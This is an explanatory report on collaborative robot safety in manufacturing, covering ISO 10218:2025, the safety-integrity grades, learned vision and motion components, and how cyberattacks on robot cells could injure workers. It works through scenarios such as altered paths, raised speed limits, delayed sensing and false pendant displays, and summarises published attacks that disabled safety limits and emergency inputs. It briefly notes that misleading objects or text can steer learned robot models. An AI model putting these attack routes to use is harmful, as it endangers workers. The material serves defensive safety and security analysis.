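# AI-enabled collaborative robots in manufacturing: where cybersecurity and functional safety overlap

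## What keeps a person safe beside a collaborative robot?

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an industrial robot arm that works in the same space as people, with no fence between them. Factories use cobots to load machines, drive screws, lift heavy parts and stack boxes. A conventional industrial robot does similar jobs faster and with heavier loads, but it works behind a barrier, which provides most of the protection by keeping people out of the arm's reach. Because a cobot has no such barrier, it needs other safeguards to protect the people beside it.

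J. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin, two professors at Northwestern University, invented the cobot in 1996. The first cobots were safe because they had no power of their own; the worker pushed the load and the machine only steered it. Today's cobots have a motor in every joint, and a control system protects the worker. It measures where the arm is, how fast it moves, how hard it presses and, in many workplaces, where the person stands. It then slows or stops the arm in time. Engineers use the term "functional safety" for the part of safety that depends on a control system responding correctly when needed. Functional safety depends on sensors, software, stored settings and network connections, all of which people can alter, by mistake or on purpose.

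EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, cites a 2024 survey of working conditions in which 10% of respondents in industry reported using collaborative robots (cobots) in their workplace. Most of these machines still work next to people independently or in turn, rather than collaborating with them in any strong sense.

### The parts of a typical cell

A worker and a robot arm might assemble steel brackets together at a workbench. The arm weighs 20 kg and can lift 5 kg. It picks a bracket out of a bin, sets it in a fixture, waits while the worker presses in a rubber seal, and then holds the finished part in front of a camera for inspection. The bench and everything on and around it make up a robot cell.

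Each joint of the arm contains a motor, a brake and sensors that measure angle and often torque. A gripper is attached at the wrist (any tool in that position is called an end effector in the standards). Software locates the brackets using images from a camera over the bin. The task controller, a computer in a cabinet under the bench, runs the task program, which determines where the arm goes next, how fast it moves, and when the gripper closes.

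A second unit, the safety controller, often shares the cabinet but has a much narrower job. It reads the emergency-stop button, the joint sensors and a laser scanner that covers the floor around the bench, compares the readings with stored limits, and slows or stops the arm if one is crossed. For the rest of this report, the most important fact about the cell is that one part decides what the robot does, while a separately rated part may only limit or stop it.

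The cell also has a teach pendant, the handheld screen on which a technician programs the arm, and a network link. The link carries production orders in and inspection results out. Engineers may also use it to send new programs, and the integrator, the firm that bought the arm, gripper and sensors and built the cell from them, may log in remotely to fix a fault. European machinery law classifies the bare arm as "partly completed machinery", so the integrator makes most of the decisions that determine whether the worker gets hurt.

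### Four ways to share the space

The main international safety standard for collaborative robots is ISO 10218, reissued in February 2025. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers and Part 2 is for integrators. EU-OSHA describes four protective methods that an integrator can choose from and combine.

In monitored standstill, the arm stops when the worker reaches into the shared space, and the safety controller checks that it stays stopped. The motors stay powered so that the arm can resume as soon as the worker withdraws. This method suits the step in the bracket cell where the worker presses in the seal. However, the worker's hands are then under a powered arm, and only the monitoring prevents an unexpected start.

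In hand-guided control, the worker steers the arm with a handle or joystick that has an emergency stop and an enabling device. The enabling device is a switch that allows motion only while the worker operates it, so the arm stops when the worker lets go. The arm does not move on its own, and the control system still limits its speed and position.

Speed and separation monitoring lets the person and the robot move at the same time without touching. Safety-rated laser scanners, depth cameras or radar measure the distance to the nearest person. The control system calculates how far the person and the arm could move before the arm brakes to a stop, and it keeps the gap larger than that. The faster the arm moves, the larger the gap must be. If the gap becomes too small, the arm makes a protective stop and resumes once the person steps back. The method depends on reliable detection and accurate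 stored figures for response time and braking. If the arm needs more room to stop than its settings indicate, it will stop too late even when every component is working properly.

Power and force limiting is the safety method most people associate with cobots. It allows contact between the arm and a person, but the control system keeps speed, force and pressure below the level that causes injury. When sensors in or on the arm detect contact, the arm stops and may back away to free the person. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), which compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of the standard, reports that Part 2 of the 2025 edition lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. The limits distinguish transient contact, in which the arm bumps a hand that can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which the arm traps the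 hand against the bench. EU-OSHA points out that the protective stop usually needs contact to trigger it. The first touch therefore has to be harmless by design, which is why these arms have rounded, padded surfaces and no sharp edges.

### Why ISO 10218:2025 rates the application and not the robot

The padding on the robot's arm does not cover a steel bracket held in its gripper. If the arm presses with 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag, through a flat pad of 10 square centimetres, the pressure is 5 newtons per square centimetre, which feels like a firm push. If the corner of the bracket makes contact over only a tenth of a square centimetre, the pressure is 500 newtons per square centimetre, a hundred times as much with the same arm and settings. A heavy or sharp gripper raises the same problem, as does a part that slips out of the gripper at speed.

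The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 drops the term "collaborative robot" and requires the integrator to assess the risk of the whole collaborative application, a robot task in which people and a moving robot share a workspace. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the application includes the workpiece, the task program and the supporting machines as well as the robot and its tool. Where contact is possible, the integrator also has to measure the forces and pressures that a person would receive.

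*How Robots Work Alongside Humans*, published by the robot makers' trade association, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), claims that cobots most often need no additional safety measures on the factory floor. That marketing claim is hard to reconcile with the 2025 standard. The measures a cobot needs depend on its task, so they can't be determined from the arm's data sheet. A cobot moving foam packaging may need very few, but one moving freshly cut sheet metal past someone's forearm may need a scanner, a lower speed or a fence.

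Because the task program counts as part of the application, its security affects safety. If someone edits the program so that the arm carries the bracket at face height instead of waist height, the application is no longer the one the integrator assessed, even though the hardware hasn't changed.

### How reliable a safety function has to be

A safety function is a single, specified protective action of the control system. Examples include stopping the arm if a person comes closer than the permitted distance, and keeping the gripper's speed at or below 250 millimetres per second in manual mode. Each function depends on several components acting in sequence. In the bracket cell, the stop on approach needs the scanner to detect the person, the safety controller to decide correctly, and the drives and brakes to stop the arm.

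Two standards grade how dependable such a chain is. ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels (PL), which run from a to e, and IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SIL), which run from 1 to 3 for machinery. Both tie the grade to the expected rate of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the safety function unable to act when someone needs it. If a scanner breaks and stops the arm unnecessarily, that is a safe failure.

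| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 |
| PL e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 |

The designer adds up the dangerous failure rates along the chain. If the scanner contributes 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the safety controller 1 × 10⁻⁷ and the drives and brakes 2 × 10⁻⁷, the function fails dangerously at 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, inside the band for PL d. The grade also depends on rules that both standards set for circuit structure, self-testing and software development. Designers usually reach PL d with two channels that check each other, so that a single fault makes them disagree and stops the machine.

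Dangerous failures are rare in any one cell but add up across many. The highest rate PL d allows is about one dangerous failure per million hours, or one in about 114 years of continuous running. A thousand cells that each run 4,000 hours a year accumulate four million hours, so at that rate their owners should expect about four dangerous failures a year in total for each safety function. Few of these would injure anyone, because a person would also have to be exposed to the hazard before a self-test or inspection found the fault.

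The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 set a general requirement of PL d or SIL 2 for every robot's safety functions. The 2025 edition divides robots into two classes. Class I covers robots whose moving arm weighs at most 10 kg, that exert at most 50 newtons and that move at no more than 250 millimetres per second. Their safety functions need only PL b or SIL 1. Any robot that exceeds one of those limits belongs to Class II and needs PL d or SIL 2. The 20 kg arm in the bracket cell is therefore Class II, regardless of its speed or force. Hartmann and colleagues read the change as a way to make safety cheaper on small machines, which seems right. However, the class describes only the arm, so a Class I arm stays in Class I even when it holds a blade, and the assessment of the application has to address that hazard.

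### Where learned components now sit

A cell can run entirely on written instructions. According to EU-OSHA, some cobots depend on complex deterministic programming, while others increasingly use machine learning and computer vision. A learned component is software whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of specifying it in written instructions. The bracket cell could include five learned components.

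The most familiar use of AI in these robots is finding parts. A neural network estimates the position and orientation of each bracket from an image of the bin, a task that is tedious to program by hand when parts overlap. At the end of the process, another network passes or rejects the finished part from a photograph. Between these two stages, a language model can turn a supervisor's written request ("left-hand brackets first, leave out the rusty ones") into a sequence of steps. A learned motion policy can then move the arm by converting sensor readings into joint commands many times a second. A vision-language-action model combines several of these jobs by turning camera images and a written instruction directly into motion, which leaves no task program for an engineer to read and check.

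All four of those jobs belong to the task side of the cell. If the safety controller and its limits are sound, the controller applies the same speed limit and protective stop to a bad grasp or a poor plan as it does to a badly written program. The robot can still ruin the product or injure someone by dropping it on their foot.

The fifth job, finding people, differs from the others because it may or may not be part of a safety function. If a learned detector slows the arm early when someone approaches, and the rated laser scanner remains in place as a backup, a missed person causes a harder stop a moment later. If the integrator instead removes the scanner and relies on the detector to measure the distance to the person, the detector becomes part of a safety function, and a missed person can cause a collision. The second arrangement is commercially attractive because a laser scanner measures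 the distance to whatever interrupts its beam, so the arm halts for a passing trolley just as it does for a technician.

### When nothing breaks and the robot still does the wrong thing

The grades in the table describe machinery that fails, but an attacker does not need to cause a failure. Behavioural compromise means that an attacker has altered or steered what the robot does, even if no component reports a fault.

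In the bracket cell, an intruder on the plant network could change the path in the task program so that the arm swings past the worker's face at a speed within the limit. The intruder could also change a stored figure that the safety controller relies on, such as the braking distance, and the controller, though working correctly, would compute the wrong gap. A learned component adds a route that needs no break-in, because a misleading object or text in the camera's view can be enough to change what the model makes the arm do. Two channels that check each other are a good defence against a broken sensor, since only one is likely to break at a time, but comparing them won't reveal an altered limit that both of them read.

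Some of these cases are more dangerous than others. As long as the safety controller has the correct limits and sensor readings, it still caps the robot's speed and force, whatever the task controller commands. Once an attacker gains access to the safety settings or the sensors they depend on, the safety controller no longer reliably enforces that cap.

Protecting the cell against intruders is a separate discipline with its own standards, chiefly IEC 62443, a series on the security of industrial control systems. Under IEC 62443, the owner first divides the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and conduits, which are the communication paths between zones. The safety controller might form one zone, the task controller and cameras another, and the office network a third, with a firewall on the conduit between the office and the cell. The owner then sets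 a target security level for each zone and conduit according to the attacker it has to withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse. Level 2 covers deliberate attack with simple means, few resources and general skills. Level 3 assumes sophisticated means, moderate resources and specific knowledge of industrial control systems, and level 4 assumes the same knowledge with extensive resources and strong motivation. No formula converts these levels into the similar-looking SILs, which correspond to rates of failure rather than kinds of attacker.

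### Why firms want fenceless, AI-driven cells

Fences take up floor space and fix the layout of a line, and a fenced robot cannot pass a part to a person. The IFR argues that cobots appeal to companies without engineering expertise because they fit into existing production areas and workers can program them by guiding the arm or tapping a tablet. These companies are unlikely to employ anyone to look after the security of a networked robot.

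Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, and IFR forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029. It attributes the growth partly to labour shortages, demographic change, and advances in artificial intelligence, machine vision and sensing that let robots do more kinds of jobs. Cobots rose from 2.8% of new installations in 2017 (just over 11,000 units) to nearly 12% in 2024 (more than 64,500 units), according to Plastech's *Automotive leads new installs*, a trade-press summary of IFR's figures. These figures probably understate how common it is to work beside an unfenced robot, because IFR counts only robots with power- and force-limiting functions as cobots. This excludes conventional arms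 that share space with people under speed and separation monitoring.

Practitioners' views of current safety technology are harder to establish. The best recent evidence is *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (July 2025) from Fraunhofer IPA, the German research institute for manufacturing engineering and automation. The institute surveyed and interviewed 203 industry experts across Europe in winter 2024, including robot manufacturers, integrators and companies that use robots. When asked how likely their facility was to invest in fenceless robots within two years, 71% gave answers for stationary cobots ranging from pilot tests to "every project". Safety was the concern that respondents raised most often.

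In a Fraunhofer IPA study, 53% of respondents found current safety technology inadequate for reducing the risks of fenceless robots. The study's list of key findings gives this as a share of all participants, but the detailed results restrict it to those with experience of risk assessment. The figure therefore reflects the judgement of a smaller, better-informed group; the charts in the study have between 50 and 165 respondents each. The reasons they gave were poor economic feasibility, limited situational awareness (the equipment detects too little of what is happening around it), and difficulties with handling parts and tools, rather than failure rates.

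More than 40% of participants reported using established measures such as laser scanners, light curtains and limits on the robot's axes and space. In the survey's section on AI, 59% saw high potential in real-time risk alerts, 54% in software that predicts a person's next action, and 44% in safety settings that adapt automatically. In free-text answers, 22% of the experts asked for AI-enabled sensors that can tell people from objects. If such a sensor replaces the scanner instead of assisting it, the worker's protective stop will depend on a machine-learning component.

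## How can a cyberattack on a robot cell injure someone?

A cyberattack can injure a worker in the same ways as an ordinary malfunction. The arm can strike someone, trap them against something solid, or expose them to whatever it is holding. *Robot Hazards* (Alzola Kirschgens, Zamalloa Ugarte and colleagues, 2018) describes two early deaths from accidents with conventional industrial robots. In 1979 a parts-retrieval arm at a Ford plant in Michigan hit Robert Williams on the head, and in 1981 an arm at a Kawasaki plant in Japan pinned Kenji Urada against another machine. The paper, whose authors work for a robot-security company, presents such cases as a warning of what a hacked robot could do. The deaths are good evidence of the harm a powerful arm can do to a body, but they provide no evidence of how often robots will be attacked.

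An attack could also look like an accident. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-driven robots, notes that drifting parameters, mechanical wear and missed control deadlines can disturb the arm's motion by the same route as a compromised controller. Investigators would need event logs to tell the two apart. Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues knew of no published work on doing this for cobots (*Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots*, 2020).

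Whether a cyberattack injures someone depends on which part of the robot cell it affects, because the protective methods rely on different equipment and data.

| What the attacker alters | What still protects the worker | What the worker loses |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Speed and force limits, protective stops, monitored standstill | The integrator's assessment of what the arm may touch, where and with what |
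| The sensing of people | Force limits, if the cell has them; the emergency stop | Speed and separation monitoring, and any standstill that the same sensor triggers |
| The safety settings | Padding, and devices that don't use the altered setting | Every method that uses the altered setting |
| The robot state on the operator's screen | All automatic safety functions | A sound basis for deciding when to approach |
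| The number of false stops | Every method, until someone bypasses one | The bypassed method |

### A different task within the same limits

An intruder who edits the bracket cell's task program can send the arm along a new path that stays within every stored limit. *From bits to atoms* describes a similar outcome for altered network messages, where the robot carries out a task that is correctly formed under the communication protocol but physically unsafe.

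How much the intact limits help depends on which part of the body the arm hits. ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification that set contact limits for cobots, models a collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the robot, the other is the struck part of the body, and the spring is the soft tissue. On impact the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, and at that instant the force on the tissue peaks. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the permitted speed by setting the energy that goes into the spring equal to the energy it holds at the force limit:

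½ × μ × v² = F² ÷ 2k, and therefore v = F ÷ √(μ × k)

Here v is the permitted speed, F the force limit and k the stiffness of the body part. The effective mass μ combines the two masses through 1/μ = 1/m(body) + 1/m(robot). The specification estimates the robot's mass as its load plus half the mass of its moving parts. For the bracket cell, with a 5 kg load and a 20 kg arm, that comes to 15 kg.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's constants for the chest, which are a force limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. The force limit applies to sustained pressure and doubles to 280 N for a brief impact. If the robot's effective mass is 15 kg, the reduced mass of the robot and chest is 40 × 15 ÷ 55, or 10.9 kg, and the permitted speed is 280 ÷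 √(10.9 × 25,000), about 0.54 m/s.

These limits still apply under the current standard, ISO 10218-2:2025. Zanella and colleagues report that its Annex M repeats them unchanged, and Hartmann and colleagues also found the values retained. The annex is guidance, but the binding text refers integrators to it. The stiffness and mass figures are modelling values from the 2016 body model.

If the intruder raises the path from chest height to face height, the arm still travels at 0.54 m/s because the safety controller is enforcing the speed limit for the chest. The same table gives the face a limit of 65 N, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a mass of 4.4 kg, so the model predicts a force of about 270 N. That is four times the limit, and it would still be twice the higher limit for brief impacts if that allowance applied to the face. The arm would have to slow to 0.13 m/s to stay within 65 N.

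Trapping makes a similar difference. A hand that can recoil has an effective mass of only 0.6 kg, and the formula allows the arm to hit it at about 1.35 m/s. A hand resting against the fixture can't recoil, so Zanella and colleagues recommend treating its mass as infinite, which cuts the permitted speed to 0.26 m/s. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives similar figures for two commercial arms striking the back of a hand, 0.26 m/s for a UR10e and 0.32 m/s for a KUKA iiwa. An altered path that ends at the fixture instead of in open air can therefore make a previously acceptable speed about five times too high.

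Integrators may have missed this case even without an attacker. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that the definitions of contact in ISO/TS 15066 mix up whether the body part can recoil with how long the contact lasts. Two competent assessors could therefore class the same quick pinch differently and arrive at different speed limits.

Contact detection comes too late to reduce the force of the initial impact. In the spring model, the force peaks after (π/2) × √(μ/k), or about 33 milliseconds for the chest, so an arm that needs 100 milliseconds to react starts braking after the peak. Detection does shorten any squeeze that follows, which matters a great deal when a hand is trapped.

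The other protective methods still work fairly well when an attacker alters the task. The arm stops when the scanner detects someone, provided the scanner covers the new path, and it holds its position during a monitored standstill. If the integrator had set a safety-rated limit on the space the arm may enter, that limit would also stop the arm before it reached face height.

### Tools and workpieces that the limits don't cover

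All these speeds assume blunt contact. Kirschner and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 covers only blunt shapes and that integrators following it should avoid sharp contact in all cases, so it gives no safe speed for a blade. Brief sharp contact may only graze the skin, but a sharp tool that keeps pressing on a trapped body part can cut or stab it.

An attacker can make the bracket hit a worker corner-first by changing only the angle of the robot's wrist. The corner concentrates the arm's force, so the permitted speed is lower. Zanella and colleagues say the tabulated forces typically assume a contact area of no more than one square centimetre, and the permitted speed is proportional to that area. If a tenth of a square centimetre touches the chest, the permitted speed drops from 0.54 m/s to about 0.05 m/s.

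Limits on speed and force do not make a hot casting safe to touch. A heavier workpiece increases the force of a collision only slightly. Doubling the load from 5 kg to 10 kg raises the force of a chest impact at 0.54 m/s from 280 N to about 310 N. The greater danger from a heavy workpiece is that the gripper drops it. A 5 kg part that falls one metre lands with about 49 joules of energy, whereas chest tissue in the model stores less than 1.6 joules at its force limit. Speed limits do not prevent a drop, because the arm can be stationary when the gripper opens. Many grippers hold their load when the power fails, but this does not stop them from opening on command.

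Gleirscher and colleagues analyse an open-sided cell in which a robot exchanges parts with an operator sitting outside and carries them to a spot-welding machine. The two accidents in their analysis are a collision with the robot arm and burns from welding sparks, a hazard that comes from the process rather than the robot. When someone comes close to the welding spot, the cell has to bring the arm to a monitored standstill and switch off the welding machine.

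Suppose only the task program turned off the welder in such a cell. An attacker who altered the program could then turn the welder on while the arm was stationary beside the operator, as it should be. If the safety controller cuts the welder's power directly, the altered program can't override it. The same reasoning applies to grippers, screwdrivers and glue guns, and it supports the authors' remark that the tool or load often poses a greater threat than the robot. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard adds a table of tool hazards and an annex on gripper design. These additions prompt the integrator to consider tool hazards, but they don't ensure that the safety controller can cut the welder's power.

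### People detected late or not at all

Speed and separation monitoring protects people by preventing contact, so it fails in a different way. The required gap, which Hartmann and colleagues say is now calculated by a binding annex of ISO 10218-2:2025, has five parts:

S = v(person) × (T(reaction) + T(stopping)) + v(robot) × T(reaction) + B + C + Z

The first term is the distance the person walks while the robot reacts and stops. The second is the distance the arm covers before it begins to brake, and B is its braking distance. C, the intrusion distance, is how far someone can reach into the protected area before the sensor responds, and Z covers uncertainty about where the person and robot are. Unless the cell measures the person's speed, the integrator assumes 1.6 m/s, a walking speed that *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) takes from the standard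 ISO 13855.

If the arm moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and needs another 0.4 seconds and 0.2 m to stop, and C and Z together come to 0.3 m, the calculation runs:

S = 1.6 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4 m

The times are realistic. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) used a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.43 seconds for its robot. The person's movement alone would cover 0.85 m in that time.

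Suppose that an attacker or a faulty update delays the sensor data by 0.2 seconds and the safety controller doesn't register the delay. The true reaction time is then 0.3 seconds, and the cell needs a separation of 1.6 × 0.7 + 1.0 × 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.92 m, but the controller still maintains only 1.4 m. If the person keeps walking towards the arm and the arm brakes at a steady rate, it is still moving at about 0.3 m/s when they meet. If the person has already used up the 0.3 m margin by reaching in, it is moving at nearly 0.7 m/s. With a hidden delay of about 0.44 seconds, even a person who starts the full 1.4 m away meets the arm before it begins to brake.

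*A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) counts data collection and processing on local or cloud computers as part of the time needed to detect a worker. An attacker could delay detection by slowing any of these steps. A safety-rated link should make this harder, because the 2025 standard requires countermeasures against delayed and corrupted messages, and a late message can trigger a stop. A camera system that feeds the distance calculation over an ordinary network has no such protection.

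An attacker may also make the sensor miss the person entirely, so the arm doesn't slow down. A later section covers one way to do this, which is to deceive a learned detector. The consequences grow as cells allow people closer to the robot. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that let a robot keep working with someone about 0.2 m away, as long as the system continuously measures the person's position. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers that distance in an eighth of a second.

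Power and force limiting would still protect the worker at lower speeds, but a cell that relies on separation often runs too fast for it to be effective. At 1.0 m/s, the bracket arm would hit a stationary worker's chest with about 520 N, nearly twice the limit. The emergency stop also works, but only if someone sees the problem in time to press it.

### Altered safety settings

If an attacker raises the stored speed limit for contact from 0.54 m/s to 1.5 m/s, the predicted force on the chest rises in proportion, from 280 N to about 780 N.

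That force would not necessarily cause a serious injury. As Zanella and colleagues explain, the body limits rest largely on an experiment at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded when pain began. Pain begins below the level that causes even mild injury, so a small excess may do no harm. Researchers have little data on mild injury in living people, because most injury thresholds come from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and accident reconstructions. The calculation therefore shows that the protection has failed, but it can't predict how severe an injury would be.

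If the cell calculated its speed limit from the formula and someone entered a load of zero instead of 5 kg, the limit would rise to 0.63 m/s and the force to about 330 N, which is 17% too high. The speed limit itself is a far more attractive target. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory where the arm slowed to 70% of its nominal speed in the zone near people. The safety analysis found this acceptable for contact with hands, arms and torso, and left out the head as an unlikely point of contact. Meeting the threshold for the head would mean slowing the arm to about 43%, which engineers could do by changing one low-level speed limit, without retraining the safety monitor. An intruder who could write to that setting could just as easily raise it. Because energy rises with the square of speed, an arm at 70% carries more than two and a half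 times the energy of one at 43%.

The separation formula depends just as much on its inputs. If the bracket arm moved at 2.0 m/s and braked at the same rate as before, it would need a gap of 2.74 m. A controller with a stored robot speed of 1.0 m/s would still keep a gap of 1.4 m.

Figures can also be too optimistic without an attack. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a gap of 0.236 m, before sensor margins, for a UR10e arm that moves at 5 m/s and stops in 0.1 seconds and 50 mm. But an arm that brakes steadily from 5 m/s in 0.1 seconds travels 250 mm, which would bring the gap to about 0.44 m. The formula still produces a result when two of its inputs contradict each other, so somebody has to measure how far the real arm travels before it stops.

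If a cell switches between protective methods, the rule for choosing between them also needs protection from attackers. In the welding cell that Gleirscher and colleagues analyse, the robot changes to power and force limiting when the operator approaches the hand-over area while the arm is bringing a part there. If someone walks into the cell itself, the robot changes to speed and separation monitoring. An attacker who altered the rule could make the robot use the wrong method for the situation, even if each method still worked correctly.

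Protections that don't depend on the altered setting remain in place. The arm keeps its rounded surfaces, and a separately wired emergency stop still removes power. The enabling device on a hand-guided arm still works if its circuit bypasses the altered software. However, the arm may move faster than expected until the worker lets go. If an attacker raises the contact speed limit, the scanner still works, but the gap between the worker and the arm must allow for the higher speed.

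### A false robot state on the operator's screen

Workers also protect themselves by checking the pendant before they reach into the cell. An attacker who can alter the display could make it show that the robot has stopped when the arm is in automatic mode and only waiting for its next part. Gleirscher and colleagues reproduce a list of five types of robot attack from the security firm Trend Micro. The list gives operator injury as the effect of two types, altering the robot state shown to the operator and altering the robot's actual state. For the other three, which tamper with control parameters, calibration and production logic, it gives defective products or a damaged robot.

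That division does not always hold in a cell without fences. A change to the production logic can move the arm's path to face height, as in the bracket example, and endanger the worker as well as the product.

A false display does not affect the automatic safety functions, so if the worker reaches into a monitored area, the scanner still detects them and the arm still stops. The danger is greater during programming, maintenance and fault-finding, when a technician may work inside the arm's reach and depend more on knowing which mode the arm is in. Switching off the power and locking the switch in the off position protects the technician whatever the screen shows.

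An attack could also injure someone when the cell restarts. In the welding cell, after someone has been inside, the robot and the welder resume only when that person has left and acknowledged a safety notification on the operator's interface. If an attacker made the display show an empty cell, an operator could acknowledge the notification while a colleague was still inside. A reliable presence sensor would prevent the restart, but if the cell required only the acknowledgement, the robot and the welder could start with the colleague inside.

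### Repeated false stops and bypassed safeguards

An attacker can also do harm by making the robot stop too often. Each false stop is safe in itself but interrupts production. If there are 60 in an eight-hour shift and each takes 30 seconds to clear, the cell loses half an hour. Under that pressure, a supervisor may shrink the scanner's protective zone or switch it off until someone can find the fault. The attacker then needs no access to the safety controller, because an authorised person has made the change.

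The evidence that malicious stops would lead workers to bypass a scanner is indirect. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard includes guidance on preventing people from bypassing safeguards at manual loading stations, which suggests that the committee considered bypassing a real problem. Kenji Urada's death in 1981 shows how a bypass can defeat a working safeguard. According to factory officials whom Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues cite, unhooking the wire fence around the robot would have cut the robot's power, but Urada apparently jumped over the fence. Neither example involves an attacker, and the link to malicious stops is an inference from how people respond to a machine that keeps interrupting them.

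Until someone makes that change, all the protective methods still work. Afterwards, the outcome depends on what protection the cell has besides the scanner. An arm already limited to 0.54 m/s for contact with the chest would still meet that limit, as long as the contact didn't involve the worker's face or hands or a sharp workpiece. But if the arm was running at 1.0 m/s because the scanner was supposed to keep people clear, no remaining protective method would act before the first impact.

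## What have attacks on real industrial robots shown?

In laboratories and on simulators, security researchers have taken over commercial robot controllers, made an arm less accurate, shown operators a false robot state and rewritten stored safety limits. The clearest real-world attack on a safety controller used malware called Triton and targeted a petrochemical plant rather than a robot cell.

### Full control of a caged ABB robot

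In 2017, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues from Politecnico di Milano and the security firm Trend Micro published *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, which they believed was the first systematic study of its kind. They tested an ABB IRB140, a six-axis arm that carries up to 6 kg, with ABB's widely used IRC5 controller. The IRB140 is a conventional robot that has to work inside a cage.

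The researchers took over the controller's main computer from the network without a valid password. They could then rewrite task programs and settings, and install altered software on the teach pendant. The components inside the cabinet trusted each other, so controlling the main computer gave the researchers a way to compromise the rest.

To measure the effect on accuracy, Quarta and colleagues altered one control parameter for one joint and told the arm to move in a straight horizontal line. Its path shifted by less than 2 mm. That would hardly matter for stacking boxes, but they point out that it can be enough to ruin a machined part.

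They also altered the pendant's display to show the motors off and the robot in manual mode while the motors were on and the robot was in automatic mode. An operator who trusted the display could have walked up to an arm that the attacker could move.

The team prepared calibration settings that would drive the robot's joints past their mechanical limits. They did not test the settings on the robot, but showed the files to a technician who normally operated it. In the technician's opinion, the settings would be destructive.

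The IRC5 keeps its basic safety functions on a separate board, made mostly of relays and simple circuits that users can't program. The emergency stop, the enabling switch on the pendant and the keyed switch between manual and automatic mode are all wired to this board. An operator who noticed the arm moving abnormally could therefore still stop it, although a false display might make them react too late. The software checks on speed and position were much weaker, because an attacker who controlled the main computer could change them. Quarta and colleagues report no test in which the safety board had to stop a hijacked arm.

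The researchers' most worrying finding for cobots was that an attacker could probably switch ABB's YuMi between manual and automatic mode without the operator's involvement. The YuMi used a software panel on the pendant to change modes, whereas the IRB140 had a keyed switch. The researchers concluded this from analysing software alone and had no YuMi on which to test it.

ABB confirmed the flaws, patched or mitigated all of them, and issued a security advisory before the paper appeared. *Rogue Robots*, a companion report, describes ABB as unusually ready to act on the findings. But the company disagreed about one weakness, the poor protection of stored passwords. It regarded this as intended, because the login system was meant more to prevent user mistakes than to keep attackers out.

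Robots with current software no longer have these particular flaws, but older machines may. Quarta and colleagues explain that robots stay in service for many years and that owners put off updates for fear of downtime or new bugs.

### Five classes of attack

Quarta and colleagues group attacks on robots into five classes by what the attacker changes. Their experiments cover some classes much better than others.

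| What the attacker changes | Effect on the product | Effect on the robot | Effect on the operator | Evidence from the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control settings for the joints | Inaccurate cuts or welds | Vibration and mechanical stress | The arm overshoots or presses too hard | Loss of accuracy measured on the robot |
| Robot state shown to the operator | None | None | The operator approaches a live robot | False display shown on a real pendant |
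| Actual robot state | Unnoticed changes to the workpiece | Wear from repeated starts and stops | The arm moves at full speed when the operator expects manual mode | Mode change inferred from YuMi software |
| Task program | Small defects or sabotaged parts | Possible damage from harmful movements | Possible injury from an unexpected path | Control of the programs, but no defective part produced |
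| Calibration data | Wrong positions | Erratic movement, or repeated stops | The arm moves unexpectedly | Harmful settings prepared but not run |

The researchers judged that all five classes of attack can endanger the operator, but the Trend Micro list that Gleirscher and colleagues reproduce links only two of them to operator injury.

An attacker still has to reach the controller. Using two public search services that index internet-connected devices, the team found 28 robots from five manufacturers reachable from the internet. They counted only robots that could be identified through one common file-transfer service, so the total would have missed others.

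They also surveyed 50 robotics experts, 20 of whom replied. Of those who answered, 30% had robots reachable from the internet, 28% did not enforce access controls on the robot's controller, and more than half did not consider a cyberattack realistic. About 30% found the default safety measures too limiting for some uses, and 60% had customised them, which is some evidence that people alter safeguards that get in their way. Most respondents were academics, so these percentages are weak evidence about factories in general.

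### Altered safety settings on a cobot

Later in 2017, Lucas Apa and Cesar Cerrudo of the security firm IOActive published attacks on cobots and home robots. They had found about 50 flaws in products from six vendors, according to Dark Reading's *How to Hack a Robot*. The demonstration most relevant to factories involved the UR3, UR5 and UR10 arms made by the Danish company Universal Robots.

IOActive's *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots* reports that an attacker on the network could combine six flaws to change the arm's safety limits and remove the virtual boundaries around its workspace. The attacker could also disable the inputs from emergency buttons and sensors, and then move the arm at will. In the ABB study, by contrast, the attacker could not reach the wired safety board.

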